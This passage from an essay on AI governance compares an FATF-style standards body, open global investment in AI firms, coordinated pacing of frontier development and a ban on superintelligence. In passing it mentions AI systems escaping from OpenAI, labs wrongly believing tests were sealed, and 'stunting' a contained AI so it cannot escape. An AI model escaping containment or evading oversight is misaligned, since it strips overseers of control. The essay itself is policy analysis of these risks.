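A body of this kind might not need a treaty. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI, at least for now. He proposes a standards organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The G7 countries created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses how governments regulate banks, rather than the banks themselves, and publishes lists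 of governments that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with those countries. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

An AI version would check whether each country required outside safety tests, incident reports and close oversight of AI that improves itself. Members could refuse to buy AI services from countries that failed the check, or refuse to sell them chips and chip-making equipment. For example, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set this up within months.

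Laws are easy to check because governments publish them, but it is much harder to find out whether a laboratory obeys them. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic believed that tests were sealed when they weren't. The threat of exclusion would also be least convincing against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Still, a standard that both adopted for the sake of trade would be much better than none.

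Common containment rules do nothing to stop companies from abusing their own systems, and might make abuse easier by keeping the strongest models inside the laboratories for longer. They also don't end the race, because each company would train as many dangerous systems as before, but with better containment.

### Selling shares in the AI company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that AGI should be developed by ordinary companies whose shares people and governments all over the world can buy. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom considers the present market a rough approximation of this arrangement, and thinks the proposal may be most useful as an argument against moving further away from it, for instance by nationalising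 AI.

Shared international ownership of AI companies is meant to give powerful people everywhere a reason to protect the arrangement. A Chinese fund with shares in an American AI company would profit from its success and have some say in its decisions, so China would have slightly less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Shared ownership would also rely on property law, which is old and well tested, whereas a new international project would have to create its institutions in a hurry.

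Bostrom compares how unequal ownership would be under open investment and under a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. Open investment is therefore somewhat less unequal by this measure, though both are very unequal.

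Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest in the bottom class, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be spread widely, and the protection against a seizure of power depends almost entirely on how widely the votes are spread.

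The plan has two forms:

- With one company, the government would help it to get far ahead by giving it subsidies, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy them up. It could then afford to pause for safety work. It would also have a monopoly, and its shareholders and the government would have to restrain it.
- With several companies, none would have that much power and customers would benefit from lower prices. But a company that held back a harmful product might watch a rival sell it instead, and pausing could mean losing the race.

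Bostrom thinks competition is the natural default if AGI is just another useful technology, but that the risk of misaligned superintelligence might require closely coordinated development. He doesn't choose between the two. Investors could support either by buying shares in every contender, which would also protect the investors if one contender eventually won.

Neither form determines how tightly anyone would contain the AI. The government would have to set safety rules, and it might act too slowly. Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or even government representatives inside the company. Shareholders would want a return on their money, which a sealed system could hardly provide. Wide ownership makes a power grab or a war less likely if it works, but it probably makes strict containment harder to maintain.

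The promise not to seize the company is another weak point. Like MacAskill, Bostrom would strengthen the promise by placing data centres abroad and letting other countries halt the machines if enough of them agreed. A government at war might still break its promise, and China could doubt it from the start. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest is not currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

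### Slowing everyone together

If haste is the main danger, developers could slow down together and keep their separate systems. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a coordinated slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

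Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures soon after publication. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one estimate, nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was far too soft and that the security measures it mentioned would be useless once AI was seriously improving itself.

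Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the five principles he proposes for a law on frontier developers:

- They would have to assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally, as well as before releasing it.
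- Outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that were unsafe.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- A model would have to meet safety standards that matched its abilities before the company could go further.

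The waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a company needs six months to develop its next model with its current tools, and a new model would double the speed of research. Without a wait, the next model takes three months. With a 90-day wait, the company does half the work at the old speed and the other half in six weeks, for a total of four and a half months. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the wait lengthens development from 18 days to more than three months. People could use the 90 days to study the new model before it helped build a stronger one.

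Anthropic is trying a shorter version, according to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company won't use its most advanced new models for capability research until 14 days after training ends. With tenfold acceleration, that wait would stretch 18 days to about a month. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted this delay, so the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses that followed OpenAI's escapes.

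On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. This resembles stunting, the old idea of keeping a contained AI too weak to escape, but it would apply to the whole industry.

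OpenAI's reasoning differs from Amodei's in one important respect. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became intelligent enough. The company doesn't want a monopoly either. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman supporting an industry in which many companies can succeed.

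They suggest measuring ability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The measure is precise and takes fairly little computation, but a laboratory could stay within the limit and still make its model more dangerous through later training. OpenAI would use other tests as well, and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify where that limit is, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

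Pacing mainly reduces the risk of losing control, and it addresses the rivalry that produced most of the danger in Gan's model. It could also give defenders time to repair software before attackers get better tools. It does less to limit the power of the keepers, who would still have sole use of unreleased models. Amodei's evaluators might notice an abuse, but their job would be to check safety measures, not to monitor everything the chief executive asks the models.

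### Cartels and captured regulators

Competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break American antitrust law, because customers end up with less choice or higher prices. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions for this reason. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied on September 13 that the companies were asking for a cartel. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could simply slow down, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it (his statement is reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

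Following that advice could be risky, because customers might sue, arguing that a joint promise to slow down was an illegal agreement. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has, but it can't count on its rivals to do the same. A law that bound all the companies would avoid most of this problem, since they would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other.

One worry about such a law is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear. A $20 million audit takes 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*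 adds that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic, since a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works there.

Amodei replies in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies. His November plan partly supports this. It applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and マイナビニュース reports that companies would remain liable for harm caused by negligence even if they followed the rules.

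A market leader that only wanted to protect its position would also have little reason to want the waiting period. In the example above, the wait delayed a company by between one and a half and nearly three months. That is between half and nearly all of the lead that the best closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Audits and licences are easier to abuse, particularly if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Governments could reduce that danger by appointing the evaluators and exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

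The details of the law will matter more than Amodei's motives. Anthropic earlier circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Mowshowitz criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Amodei's newer plan treats federal law as a minimum that states could often exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to be more likely to pass once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

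Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to compete on responsibility, but it also competes to build the most capable AI, which draws them into that competition too. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, he doesn't think competing on both is worthwhile.

### Prohibition

Some people reject both a single project and a race, even a slow one, because either could end in superintelligence. Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, now wants the ban from that proposal without the central project. He argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not remove the threat, because the companies would still build a system nobody can control. The ban would leave other AI legal. Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban in the British Parliament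 in September 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have one in the United States.

A ban on building superintelligence deserves to be taken seriously. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, allowing even one developer to build it could be catastrophic. A ban would also prevent the people in charge of a superintelligence from using it to seize power. Other laws would still have to address the misuse of today's AI and the gradual effects of many ordinary AI systems.

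A ban need not be permanent. An earlier statement, described in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, called for one until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The proposal is similar to Altman and Brockman's limits, except that scientists and the public, rather than mainly the developers, would have to be satisfied before development continued.

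The main objection to banning superintelligence is that somebody would build it anyway. Countries that obeyed the ban would have given up their chance to build it more carefully, and might be unable to resist a country that ignored the ban. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Miotti's answer to the objection is a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with others, and enforce them through deterrence and control of the chip supply.

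That would require much the same inspections and chip controls as a worldwide monopoly, with the same weaknesses. Governments would also have to decide where superintelligence begins before anyone had built it, so they would need to set the limit at a weaker level of AI and give up some useful systems.

Rivals have more reason to accept a ban than to accept a monopoly. A ban wouldn't require China to let an American project build a superintelligence openly, though China would still have to trust that the United States wasn't building one in secret. However, under a ban no authorised project would be far enough ahead to respond if someone cheated, so the coalition would have to detect the cheating in time and be willing to stop it, possibly by force.
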